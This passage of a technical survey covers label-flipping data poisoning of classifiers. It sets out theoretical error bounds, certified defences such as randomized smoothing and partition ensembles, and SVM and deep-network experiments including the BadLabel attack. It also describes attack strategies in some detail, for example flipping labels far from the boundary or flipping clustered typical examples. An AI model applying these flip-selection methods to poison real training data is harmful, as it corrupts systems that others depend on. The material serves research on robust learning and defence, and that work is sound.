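No other loss or correction could improve much on the bound for MAE. Suppose there are two classes and two possible true labelings, A and B, which differ only in a region containing a fraction 2ρ of the data. Whichever is true, the attacker flips a random half of the labels in that region. This uses a budget of ρ and leaves the region with equal numbers of both labels.

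The learner receives the same kind of data in both cases, so it can't tell whether A or B is true. In the region, any prediction that is right under A is wrong under B. The errors under A and B therefore add up to at least 2ρ, so at least one of them is ρ or more.

With 50,000 images and a budget of 5%, the region holds 5,000 images, of which the attacker flips 2,500. A learner that gives the whole region one label has an error of 0% or 10%, depending on which label is correct. One that guesses separately for each image has an error of about 5% in both cases, and a larger dataset doesn't help either learner.

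On a perfectly learnable task, no method can guarantee an error below ρ, and minimizing MAE guarantees an error of at most 3ρ on the training inputs. A better loss could therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of three.

The argument fails if the defender has information that the attacker can't alter. If the defender has 50 randomly chosen examples with trusted labels, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one falls in a region with 10% of the data, and one is enough to distinguish A from B. Prior knowledge that makes B implausible would also help.

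### The value of choosing the examples

The same kind of argument appears in the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires an error below ε with high probability, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Diochnos calls it the method of induced distributions and uses it to prove a theorem by Kearns and Li about malicious noise. As in malicious classification noise, a coin toss with probability η picks the examples, but here the adversary may replace the input as well as the label. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is at least

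ε/(1 + ε).

The proof needs only two inputs, u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε, and two possible labeling functions that disagree only on v. The adversary controls each example with probability η, and whenever it does, it submits v with the wrong label. The learner then sees v with the right label at a rate of (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), so the learner can't tell which function is correct.

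For ε = 10%, this takes a noise rate of 9.1%. An attacker who can only flip labels, but chooses which ones, can make the two labels of v equally common with a budget of 5%, because each flip removes a right label from v and adds a wrong one. The malicious adversary can change only the examples the coin selects. Most of these are copies of u, so changing them adds wrong labels at v without removing right ones. Here, choosing the examples helps an adversary more than rewriting the inputs does.

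With the same two inputs, an attacker whose budget is barely above ε/2 can make the wrong label of v more common than the right one. A learner that minimizes its training errors then gets v wrong and has an error of ε, so the 2ρ bound for the 0–1 loss can't be lowered for such learners. Diochnos also gives an example where a fairly modest budget can make empirical risk minimization choose an extremely bad classifier.

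The PAC model closest to chosen flips is nasty classification noise, in which the adversary sees the entire sample before deciding which labels to change. The argument with two truths also applies to this model, so no learner can guarantee an error below the share of labels the adversary may change.

### Learning halfspaces with the sigmoid loss

The 2ρ bound for the 0–1 loss assumes the learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors. For linear classifiers, finding it may take too long to be practical, so a useful guarantee also has to cover the training algorithm.

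Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) give such a guarantee for halfspaces in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*. A halfspace is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, so its boundary passes through the origin. The paper defines opt as the lowest error any halfspace has on the given labels, including the wrong ones. If some halfspace separates the true classes and an attacker flips a share ρ of the labels, that halfspace disagrees only with the flipped labels, so opt is at most ρ. A learner whose error on the given labels is O(opt), meaning at most a constant times opt, then also has an error of at most a constant times ρ on the true labels.

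Without assumptions about the inputs, no efficient algorithm can achieve this, under standard complexity assumptions. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite results from 2006 and 2016 showing that even weak learning, which only requires an error slightly below one half, is computationally intractable when the labels can be arbitrary. Assumptions about the inputs make the problem easier, but even with Gaussian inputs, there is evidence that any algorithm with an error of opt + ε needs time exponential in 1/ε.

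They therefore aim for O(opt) and assume that the inputs are "well-behaved", which means the inputs have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. In every two-dimensional projection, their density must also not be too high anywhere or too low near the origin, and it must fall off fast enough far away. Gaussian distributions meet these conditions, as do log-concave ones and some whose density falls only as a power of the distance.

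The learner minimizes the average of

1/(1 + exp(y w·x/σ)), with w of length one.

This is the sigmoid loss with steepness β = 1/σ. Stochastic gradient descent reaches an error of O(opt) + ε with a probability of at least 99%. The number of examples it needs grows as d/ε⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input dimensions. Earlier algorithms achieved the same order of error, but they were more complicated and worked in several phases.

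The proof compares how much the flipped and unflipped labels contribute to the gradient. The size of an example's contribution depends on its distance from the current boundary, whether or not its label is correct. At a distance of 5σ, the slope of the loss is about 3% of its slope at the boundary. If a fraction opt of the labels is flipped, the combined contribution of the flipped labels is at most proportional to √(opt/σ). When opt is small enough compared with σ, the unflipped labels contribute more, and the gradient can't vanish unless the boundary is within an angle of order σ of the best one or its reverse. The learner discards reversed boundaries by counting training errors.

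The steepness of the loss must suit the size of the attack. With Gaussian inputs and σ = 0.01, only 0.8% of the examples lie within σ of a given boundary, so an attacker who can flip 1% of the labels could flip all of theirs. Training could then stop at a wrong boundary because the labels next to it are wrong. Under Massart noise, any sufficiently small σ works, because the right label remains more likely everywhere. With chosen flips, σ must be at least some multiple of opt, but the error also grows with σ. Since the learner doesn't know opt, it tries several values of σ and keeps the classifier with the fewest errors on the given labels.

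The theorem describes how the error grows with opt, but its constants are too large for practical use. The proof requires opt to be at most R⁴/(2¹⁵U³) times σ, where R and U describe the density of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at best. A defender planning for a flip budget of 1% therefore gets no numerical guarantee. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, so it guarantees nothing about deep networks trained with MAE.

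### Why far flips hurt convex losses

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can match the sigmoid loss on this problem. They construct one set of flips that works against every convex loss that never decreases as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of these losses the learner uses. They include cross-entropy and the hinge loss.

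The attacker flips labels only at points farther than some distance Z from the origin. It leaves some of the far labels unchanged, so that together the far labels turn the boundary in one direction. A convex loss keeps rising at least linearly as a wrongly labeled point moves away from the boundary, so a flipped label's influence on w grows with the distance of its input. The flips affect a share opt of the data, so their combined influence is of order opt × Z.

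Correctly labeled examples near the origin counteract this pull, with a force roughly proportional to the angle the boundary has turned when that angle is small. The two forces balance at an angle of order opt × Z. For inputs that are symmetric around the origin, the share of examples on which two halfspaces disagree is proportional to the angle between them, so the error is also of order opt × Z.

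The farthest distance the attacker can use, Z, depends on the inputs, since a share opt of them must lie beyond it. For Gaussian inputs in two dimensions, Z is √(2 log(1/opt)), or about 3 when opt is 1%. The table gives lower bounds on the error for three kinds of input, omitting constant factors.

| Inputs | Error of every convex loss, at least of order | Multiple of opt when opt = 1% | Multiple of opt when opt = 0.01% |
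|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt × √log(1/opt) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Log-concave, with exponential tails | opt × log(1/opt) | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, s = 3 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | 4.6 | 22 |

In the last row, s describes how fast the density falls, so a smaller s means more distant points. On Gaussian inputs, convex losses are only slightly worse than the sigmoid loss, and the unknown constants could matter more than the logarithm. The difference is larger with heavy tails, and the earlier example with 1% of the data at x = 1,000 is an extreme case.

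The unhinged loss shows that tolerance of random noise guarantees little about chosen flips. The direction of its minimizer is set by the average of y·x, which symmetric noise shortens without changing its direction. An attacker can change that direction by flipping labels at points far from the origin, because each flip shifts the average in proportion to the point's distance.

### Certificates from randomized smoothing

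The results so far bound a classifier's error rate. A certificate instead guarantees that a single prediction would stay the same if any r or fewer training labels were changed. If at most r labels have already been flipped, training on the clean labels would have given the same prediction, though that prediction can still be wrong.

The certified accuracy at r flips is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right and certifies for at least r flips. This definition lets the attacker choose a different set of flips for each test example. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy has to use one set for all of them, so accuracy under such an attack can't fall below the certified accuracy.

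Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding random flips of their own. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, and repeats this many times. The prediction is the majority vote of all the classifiers. If an attacker changes r labels, the randomly flipped label sets still look much like those without the attack, and a sufficiently large majority can't reverse. For two classes, if the winning class has a share p of the vote, the prediction is safe for

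r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

With a vote of 99%, the formula certifies 19 flips at q = 0.4 and none at q = 0.1. More random flips hide the attacker's changes better, but they make the classifiers less accurate and the votes closer.

Training thousands of networks for each prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead fit a linear classifier by least squares to fixed features, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels compared with a threshold. They can then bound the vote mathematically without sampling. The features are learned from another task or without labels, because an attacker could otherwise damage them by flipping labels.

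One of their tests uses Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. The classifier with q = 0.0001 had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels. Against a network without this defence, 23 flips or fewer were enough to change more than 99% of the predictions. By the formula, certifying 23 flips at this q requires the losing class's share of the vote to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The mathematical bound is essential because no amount of sampling could confirm a share that small.

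On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips, which is 0.35% of the labels, and it stayed above random guessing up to 427 flips. The smoothed classifier was less accurate on clean data than the undefended one, scoring 94.5% rather than 99.1% at distinguishing the digits 1 and 7. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier and found that the number of flips needed was reasonably close to the certified number, so the certified numbers aren't low merely because the proof is loose.

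These numbers are not directly comparable with the bound for MAE. With 0.35% of the labels flipped, 4ρ would be 1.4%, far below the 50% of test examples that lack a certificate on CIFAR-10. However, the MAE bound assumes a perfectly learnable task and a learner that finds the exact minimum, and it covers the average error on the training inputs. The certificates cover each test prediction separately, and a small number of flips can be enough to change almost any one prediction but not most of them at once.

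### Partition ensembles and exact certificates

Another kind of certificate comes from dividing the training data into separate parts without looking at the labels, training one classifier on each part, and taking a majority vote. A flipped label affects only one classifier. If 600 of 1,000 classifiers vote for the winning class and 200 for the runner-up, the attacker has to change about 200 votes, so the prediction is safe against roughly that many flips. This holds for any training method, so the defender could train each classifier with GCE or MAE.

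The count assumes the worst case, in which a single flip always changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, drop this assumption. For each classifier, they calculate how many flips it takes to change its vote to each other class. They then find the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly in this setting.

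To find the number for a single classifier, they use a known relation between very wide neural networks and kernel methods. A kernel is a measure of the similarity between two inputs. A network of infinite width, trained with the hinge loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. With sufficiently strong regularization, every training example has the same weight in this machine, whatever its label. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the prediction at a test input t is then the sign of

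y_1 Q(t, x_1) + y_2 Q(t, x_2) + … + y_N Q(t, x_N),

where Q is the kernel. This is also the classifier that the unhinged loss produces with that kernel.

Flipping a label only changes the sign of its term, so the attacker lowers the sum fastest by flipping the largest terms first. Suppose the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −2, which sum to 9. Flipping the 4 lowers the sum to 1, and then flipping one of the 3s lowers it to −5. The attacker needs two flips to make the sum negative, so the certificate is exactly one flip.

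With this method, a single classifier on CIFAR-10 kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The earlier partition method certified no test image beyond 500 flips. Exact counts also change the results for large ensembles. The table gives the number of flips that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand, for networks trained with squared error and strong regularization.

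| Data | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips with 10 parts | 173 flips with 1,000 parts |
| MNIST | 356 flips with 12 parts | 82 flips with 1,200 parts |

A classifier trained on a small part of the data sees few labels, so one flip is more likely to change its vote. In several tests, a single classifier trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than any ensemble. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, its certified accuracy was still almost 80% when the best ensemble's had dropped to zero. With weak regularization, however, the ensembles' certified numbers at first rise with the number of parts.

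The certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. If a network's narrowest layer has w units, its output differs from that of the infinite-width network by an amount that shrinks roughly as (log w)/√w, so the certificate may fail for a prediction close to the decision boundary. The strong regularization that improves robustness also lowers accuracy on clean data somewhat, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive. For networks of finite width, they report that an existing method for bounding the parameters during training gives bounds that become too loose to be useful within a few steps, especially with many classes.

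### Counting flips for linear classifiers

Greedy flipping works for the strongly regularized machine because the weights don't depend on the labels. In general, the learner refits its weights after every flip, and finding the smallest successful attack is much harder. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. The paper defines the robustness of a dataset at a test point as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the test point the class the attacker wants.

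Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the smallest attack is hard by converting a known hard problem, vertex cover, into it. The vertex cover problem is to find the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. They represent each point as a negative training example and each link as a positive one, and choose a test point that the attacker wants classified as negative. Flipping a point's label corresponds to adding that point to the set. A fast method for finding the smallest attack would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem quickly.

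Upper and lower bounds are easier to compute. The lower bound comes from dividing the training data into parts, solving the problem exactly on each part and adding up the results. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test point to the training data with the attacker's label, training a linear classifier, and counting the original labels it gets wrong.

Some predictions depend on very few labels. In a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels let a linear classifier fit the data and classify a particular 0 as a 4. On Census Income, which has 80,136 training labels, the lower and upper bounds on the number of flips needed to change a prediction averaged 87 and 2,542, or 0.1% and 3.2% of the labels. The median lower bound was zero, so the method guarantees nothing for at least half of the test points.

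Even a high lower bound doesn't certify a trained classifier. The definition requires a perfect fit to the changed labels, but most learners allow some training errors, so fewer flips may be enough. If a linear classifier fits the clean data perfectly and the learner minimizes the number of training errors, any number of flips below half the lower bound is safe. The bound is halved because each flip can add an error to the right classifier and remove one from a wrong classifier. The lower bound gives no such guarantee for a learner that minimizes cross-entropy or the hinge loss, because the label of one distant point can outweigh many others.

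An attacker can't rely on the upper bound to choose which labels to flip. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels identified this way, the retrained model gave the test point the desired class almost every time on several text datasets, but only 33% of the time on Census Income.

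## Tests on support vector machines

Experiments measure how much damage particular attacks do and whether a noise correction reduces it, while guarantees and certificates cover every attack within a given budget. Support vector machines (SVMs) suit such experiments because an attacker searching for damaging flips has to retrain the model many times, and SVMs train quickly on small datasets.

An SVM separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with as wide a margin as possible. It minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), plus a penalty that keeps the boundary simple. The trained machine predicts the sign of the score

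f(x) = λ_1 y_1 K(x, x_1) + … + λ_N y_N K(x, x_N) + b,

where the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. Training chooses the weights λ_i, each between zero and a fixed limit C, that minimize

½ × (the sum of λ_i λ_j y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i, j) − (λ_1 + … + λ_N),

with the same total weight for both classes. The values K(x_i, x_j) make up the kernel matrix. Examples beyond the margin on the correct side get no weight, and every example with a positive hinge loss gets the full weight C. If an attacker flips the label of an example far on the correct side, it goes from having no influence on the current boundary to having the most that any example can have.

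### Why the hinge loss is not noise-tolerant

The hinge loss is symmetric only inside the margin, where the score f(x) is between −1 and 1 and the losses on the two labels add up to 2. Outside that range, they add up to 1 + |f(x)|, so random flips penalize large scores, even correct ones.

With 30% symmetric noise on the three points of Manwani and Sastry (labelled −1 at x = 5 and x = 10, and +1 at x = 11), the expected hinge loss is lowest for f(x) = (x − 8)/3, which misclassifies the point at 10. A linear classifier that gets all three right must have either a score below −1 at 5, which raises the expected loss because that point's label may be flipped, or a score of at most 0.2 at 11.

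The same failure can occur without distant points. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) considers inputs spread uniformly over a disc, where the best possible boundary is a straight line. However low the limit on local flip rates, some pattern of flips below it keeps the hinge loss from reaching the lowest possible error, even with unlimited data.

*Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* reports that the ramp and sigmoid losses were much more robust than the SVM, but its experiments used random label flips.

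### The kernel correction

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) keeps the hinge loss and corrects the kernel matrix. The correction assumes that each recorded label flips independently with the same probability μ, and replaces each product y_i y_j in the training objective with its expected value.

Suppose two examples both have the label +1, so the product of their labels is 1. With μ = 0.1, the product stays at 1 if neither label flips or both do, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Otherwise it becomes −1. The expected product is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. In general, the correction multiplies the entry for every pair of different examples by

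(1 − 2μ)².

The diagonal entries don't change, because a label multiplied by itself is always 1.

Most of the tests use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. With this kernel and μ = 0.1, the correction multiplies the whole matrix by 0.64 and adds 0.36 to the diagonal. The second step adds a penalty of 0.18 × (λ_1² + … + λ_N²) to the training objective. The penalty is 18 for a weight of 10 on one example but 1.8 for a weight of 1 on each of ten examples, so the corrected machine spreads influence over more examples.

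The penalty also makes an example's weight proportional to its hinge loss, up to the limit C. At μ = 0.1, the weight is the loss divided by 0.36. With C = 10, an example with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.28 and one with a loss of 2 has a weight of 5.6, whereas the standard machine gives both a weight of 10. An example with a wrong label far on the other side of the boundary therefore still has more influence on the boundary than a correctly labelled example near it. A flipped label can still have a weight as high as C. The loss is also still unbounded, so the bound for bounded losses doesn't apply.

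Backward correction uses the flip rates to undo the noise in the recorded labels, whereas the kernel correction averages over further random flips of those labels. The kernel correction is a heuristic because it holds the weights fixed while averaging, although the best weights would change with each set of flips. It also uses the same μ for every example, so it cannot represent an attacker's preference for some examples over others.

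Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked SVMs with both random and chosen label flips and reported that the correction makes them more robust, though they call their study preliminary. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), their results show that chosen flips can still poison robustly trained learners.

### Corrected, least-squares and reweighted machines

In *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues tested the correction with μ = 0.15 on six two-class datasets. The datasets, which included handwritten digits, vehicle sensor recordings and simulated radio traffic, had 364 to 1,500 training examples each. They compared the correction with a standard SVM, a least-squares SVM and their own reweighted SVM. The least-squares SVM replaces the hinge loss with squared error, which gives every example some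 weight.

One attack flips the labels of the points nearest to the boundary of an SVM trained on the true labels, and another flips those of the farthest points. The alfa attack searches for the flips that most increase the loss, and alfa-tilt searches for those that most tilt the boundary. The table shows the test error in per cent, averaged over flip rates from 0% to 30% and over the six datasets.

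| Flips | Standard | Kernel correction | Least squares | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.8 | 25.3 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Nearest to the boundary | 20.3 | 28.9 | 20.7 | 17.9 |
| Farthest from the boundary | 31.3 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| Alfa | 31.4 | 32.6 | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| Alfa-tilt | 33.5 | 36.6 | 28.6 | 28.2 |

The choice of which labels to flip had a large effect on error. On the digits, the standard machine had an average error of 0.6% with random flips and 17.1% with alfa-tilt. Flipping the farthest labels requires no search, but it did almost as much harm as the flips chosen by the two searches. Flipping the nearest labels did less harm than random flips on four of the six datasets.

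Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, suggest that flipping labels far from the boundary may not generally affect SVMs with non-linear kernels. But Weerasinghe and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the labels, starting with those farthest from the boundary, raised the error of SVMs with an RBF kernel by 13 to 48 percentage points. In both studies, chosen flips could ruin an undefended SVM. One of Xiao and colleagues' attacks raised the error to almost 50% on two datasets.

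The kernel correction increased the error in 24 of the 30 combinations of dataset and attack, including all six with random flips, the kind of noise it was designed for. One reason may be that μ stayed at 0.15 while the true flip rate varied from 0% to 30%. Another may be the limit C, for which Weerasinghe and colleagues list only one value per dataset. On three datasets C was 1,024, so the standard machine gave that weight to every example with a positive hinge loss. With μ = 0.15, the corrected machine gives an example with a loss of 1 a weight of only about 2. The corrected machine is therefore regularized much more strongly, and a value of C that suits one machine may not suit the other. But the limit doesn't explain the result on the digits, where C was only 1.47 and the correction still raised the error under random flips from 0.6% to 5.2%.

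The least-squares machine did better than the standard machine against the three most damaging attacks, but almost all of its advantage came from two datasets. On the other four, its average error under alfa was 29.2%, compared with 28.8% for the standard machine. Squared error is noise-tolerant for linear classifiers under symmetric noise, but that did not consistently help here. On the radio data, the least-squares machine had a lower error under alfa-tilt (22.8%) than under random flips (27.9%). This suggests that flips chosen to hurt a standard SVM don't necessarily hurt a machine with a different loss.

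The reweighted machine had the lowest average error in every row, but it used information that a defender would normally lack. It lowers the limit C for suspicious examples to as little as a tenth. It finds these examples by comparing the arrangement of an example's same-label neighbours with that of its other-label neighbours. The method requires the distributions of this measure for flipped and unflipped examples, which Weerasinghe and colleagues estimated from training data in which they knew the flips. They suggest that a defender could simulate an attack or ask an expert instead. At a flip rate of 30%, the distributions overlapped so much that most examples received the same low weight.

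### Training against simulated flips

The kernel correction prepares the SVM for flips that fall at random. FLORAL, which Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, introduced, trains it against a simulated attacker who flips the labels with the most influence. All weights start at zero, and after a warm-up round, each round has four steps:

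1. The simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their current weights λ_i and keeps the B examples with the largest ones.
2. It picks k of these at random and flips their labels. In the experiments, B was twice k.
3. The learner calculates the gradient of the SVM's training objective with these labels and takes one small step.
4. The learner moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, which are the limits of zero and C and equal total weight for the two classes.

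The next round starts again from the recorded labels and flips a new set. Because the flipped labels change over several hundred rounds, the SVM cannot depend on the same few labels throughout training.

If an attacker has already flipped some labels in the training data, FLORAL's simulated attack can undo some of those flips. Examples with wrong labels often have large weights, so the simulated attacker tends to select them, and flipping a wrong label restores the right one. In tests on an artificial dataset called Moon, this restored 25% to 35% of the flipped labels.

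Bal and colleagues prove that the weights converge to an equilibrium between the learner and the simulated attacker if they start close enough to it and the steps are small. The theorem doesn't bound the error that a real attacker can cause.

Their experiments include the kernel correction and give it a fairer test by setting μ according to the actual flip rate. The Moon dataset has 500 training points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. The other datasets are handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and 20,000 IMDB film reviews, each of which the language model RoBERTa converted into 768 numbers. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test labels at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

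| Data and choice of flips | Standard, 10% flipped | Kernel correction, 10% | FLORAL, 10% | Standard, 25% flipped | Kernel correction, 25% | FLORAL, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, farthest from a linear boundary | 90.0 | 86.8 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 | 76.8 |
| Moon, alfa | 89.3 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Moon, alfa-tilt | 88.6 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 82.4 |
| Moon, LFA (another search) | 91.8 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
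| MNIST, largest SVM weights | 92.0 | 94.0 | 97.8 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 83.0 |
| MNIST, alfa-tilt | 97.0 | 96.6 | 98.2 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 78.8 |
| IMDB, largest loss gradients | 90.4 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

At a flip rate of 10%, the kernel correction improved accuracy in four of the seven tests, by up to 4.4 points. At 25%, it was clearly better than the standard SVM only against LFA. So a correction designed for random flips can help against a small number of flips chosen by an attacker, but the gain is unreliable even when the defender knows the flip rate. With clean labels, the correction reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 94.0% on Moon and from 99.2% to 98.7% on MNIST, and made no difference on IMDB.

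FLORAL lost at most 0.2 points with clean labels. With 25% of the labels flipped, it scored 1 to 10 points higher than the standard SVM on Moon and MNIST, but only about 0.1 points higher on IMDB. With 40% flipped, the gain on IMDB was still only half a point. The features seem to matter more than the defence on IMDB, since at the 40% flip rate the standard SVM scored 85.8% with RoBERTa's features, while RoBERTa itself scored 77.2%.

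Other defences sometimes beat FLORAL. A method that relabels examples to agree with their neighbours scored 95.4% against alfa on Moon at a flip rate of 10%, compared with 90.2% for FLORAL. But it scored 52.6% against alfa-tilt on MNIST at a flip rate of 25%. The reweighted SVM, which had the lowest average errors in the study by Weerasinghe and colleagues, did worse than the standard SVM in six of the seven tests at 25%.

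Bal and colleagues also report the highest accuracy each method reached during training, which makes FLORAL look better. Against alfa-tilt on Moon with 10% of the labels flipped, FLORAL's accuracy peaked at 97.1% before falling to 92.8%. A defender would need clean labels to measure accuracy and stop training at the peak.

### Attacks aimed at a different learner

In most of these tests, the attacker chose flips to damage a model other than the one being tested. Bal and colleagues selected the flips with a linear classifier for one Moon test and with RoBERTa for IMDB. The alfa and alfa-tilt attacks were developed against the standard SVM. In one of the MNIST tests, the flips followed the same rule that FLORAL simulates during training, which probably favoured FLORAL. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL's protection may vary under other attacks.

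The attacks were also weaker than the theory allows. On Moon and MNIST with 25% of the labels flipped, the standard SVM had errors of 18% to 29%, close to the share of labels flipped. With the same number of flips, an attacker can push the error of a sufficiently flexible learner towards 50% by flipping just over half of the labels in half of the input space.

An attacker who knew about the defence could run the corrected SVM or FLORAL while searching for labels to flip, and keep the flips that harm it most. This search would take a lot of computation. Weerasinghe and colleagues used small datasets because even attacks on a standard SVM took too much computation on larger ones, and FLORAL needs hundreds of rounds for each training run.

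## Tests on deep networks

Retraining a deep network for every candidate set of flips takes too much computation for an attacker. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) instead trained one network once, on the true labels, and used its losses to decide which labels to flip and to which class. They then tested eleven methods for learning with noisy labels against these flips.

### How BadLabel chooses the flips

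The attack keeps a score for every combination of a training image and a class. At the start, each image has a score of 1 for its true class and 0 for every other class. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, the attack subtracts from each score

α × (the loss the image would have if its label were that class).

With cross-entropy, this loss is −log p, where p is the network's probability for the class. The experiments use α = 0.1, so the score falls by 0.46 for a class with probability 0.01 and by 1.38 for a class with probability one in a million. The attack then rescales the scores and continues with the next epoch.

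After 120 epochs, each image's lowest score belongs to a class whose loss has stayed high. The attack relabels images with their lowest-scoring class, starting with the image whose lowest score is smallest, until it has used up the budget.

The loss on a wrong class is highest when an image is a typical member of its own class. The attacker therefore flips the labels of images far from class boundaries, whereas human annotators tend to mislabel ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the wrong labels form clusters, probably because similar images share the same lowest-scoring class. Within a cluster, the flip rate can be well above 50% even if the attacker can flip only 20% of all labels.

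BadLabel still only approximates the most damaging attack. It selects labels that have a high loss under a network trained on clean data, while the attacker wants a network trained on the flipped labels to make many errors. Other flips might do more damage.

### Eleven methods against the chosen flips

Zhang and colleagues flipped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. They computed the flips for the CIFAR datasets with PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and used the same network for the main tests. The table shows percentage accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test images at the best epoch, except for RoG, where it shows the average over the last ten epochs.

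| Method | Approach | Symmetric, 40% | Instance-dependent, 40% | BadLabel, 20% | BadLabel, 40% | BadLabel, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | None | 79.9 | 78.9 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 39.6 |
| T-Revision | Transition matrix | 86.8 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 36.0 |
| Peer Loss | Modified loss | 87.1 | 81.1 | 75.3 | 55.8 | 36.2 |
| Negative label smoothing | Modified loss | 84.4 | 83.7 | 78.8 | 57.7 | 36.6 |
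| AdaCorr | Relabels doubtful examples | 87.2 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 37.1 |
| Early-learning regularization | Keeps predictions near earlier ones | 91.3 | 82.1 | 85.7 | 62.6 | 35.2 |
| SOP | Learns an error term for each label | 95.6 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 66.3 | 42.6 |
| RoG | Fits a new classifier to the network's features | 74.8 | 76.7 | 85.9 | 64.2 | 35.9 |
| Co-teaching | Selects low-loss examples | 84.8 | 73.4 | 80.4 | 56.8 | 14.4 |
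| DivideMix | Selects low-loss examples | 95.1 | 85.8 | 84.8 | 58.4 | 28.4 |
| PGDF | Selects examples by training history | 96.1 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 61.5 | 34.5 |
| ProMix | Selects labels that match confident predictions | 97.0 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 24.9 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, every method except Peer Loss matched or beat plain cross-entropy, and ProMix scored only 2.5 points lower than it did under symmetric noise at the same rate. At 40%, seven of the eleven methods scored below plain cross-entropy, including ProMix, which fell to 48.4%. Only SOP beat plain cross-entropy at 60%, and no method did at 80%, where four methods did worse than random guessing.

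Under BadLabel, the accuracy of plain cross-entropy was close to the share of labels that the attack did not flip: 76.8% when that share was 80%, 58.8% at 60% and 39.6% at 40%. This suggests that the network learned the flipped clusters as if their labels were correct and misclassified the test images that resemble them. BadLabel therefore caused about one error per flip. In the two-class example with a flip budget of 11%, flipping a bare majority of the labels in a region caused almost two, so a better-placed attack might do considerably more harm than BadLabel with the same budget.

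Of the eleven methods, T-Revision, Peer Loss and negative label smoothing are the closest to the noise-tolerant losses and corrections. Peer Loss computes the loss on an example's recorded label, then subtracts the loss between the prediction for a second, randomly chosen example and the recorded label of a third. With two classes and class-conditional noise, the flips multiply the expected value of this difference by the same factor for every classifier, so the learner doesn't need to know the flip rates. Negative label smoothing gives the recorded label a weight above one and the other labels small negative weights, as backward correction does under symmetric noise.

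The next table shows how many points each of these three methods gained or lost on CIFAR-10 relative to plain cross-entropy.

| Method and flip rate | Symmetric | Instance-dependent | BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Revision, 20% | +4.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| T-Revision, 40% | +6.9 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| T-Revision, 60% | +8.4 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Peer Loss, 20% | +5.7 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Peer Loss, 40% | +7.2 | +2.1 | −3.0 |
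| Peer Loss, 60% | +9.2 | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Negative label smoothing, 20% | +2.2 | +4.4 | +2.0 |
| Negative label smoothing, 40% | +4.5 | +4.7 | −1.1 |
| Negative label smoothing, 60% | +5.4 | +6.8 | −3.1 |

T-Revision and Peer Loss lose most of their advantage under instance-dependent noise and all of it under BadLabel. At 40% noise, the standard deviations over five runs were about 1.5 points, so T-Revision's deficit of 1.6 points could be chance. The deficits at 60% are too large to be explained by chance.

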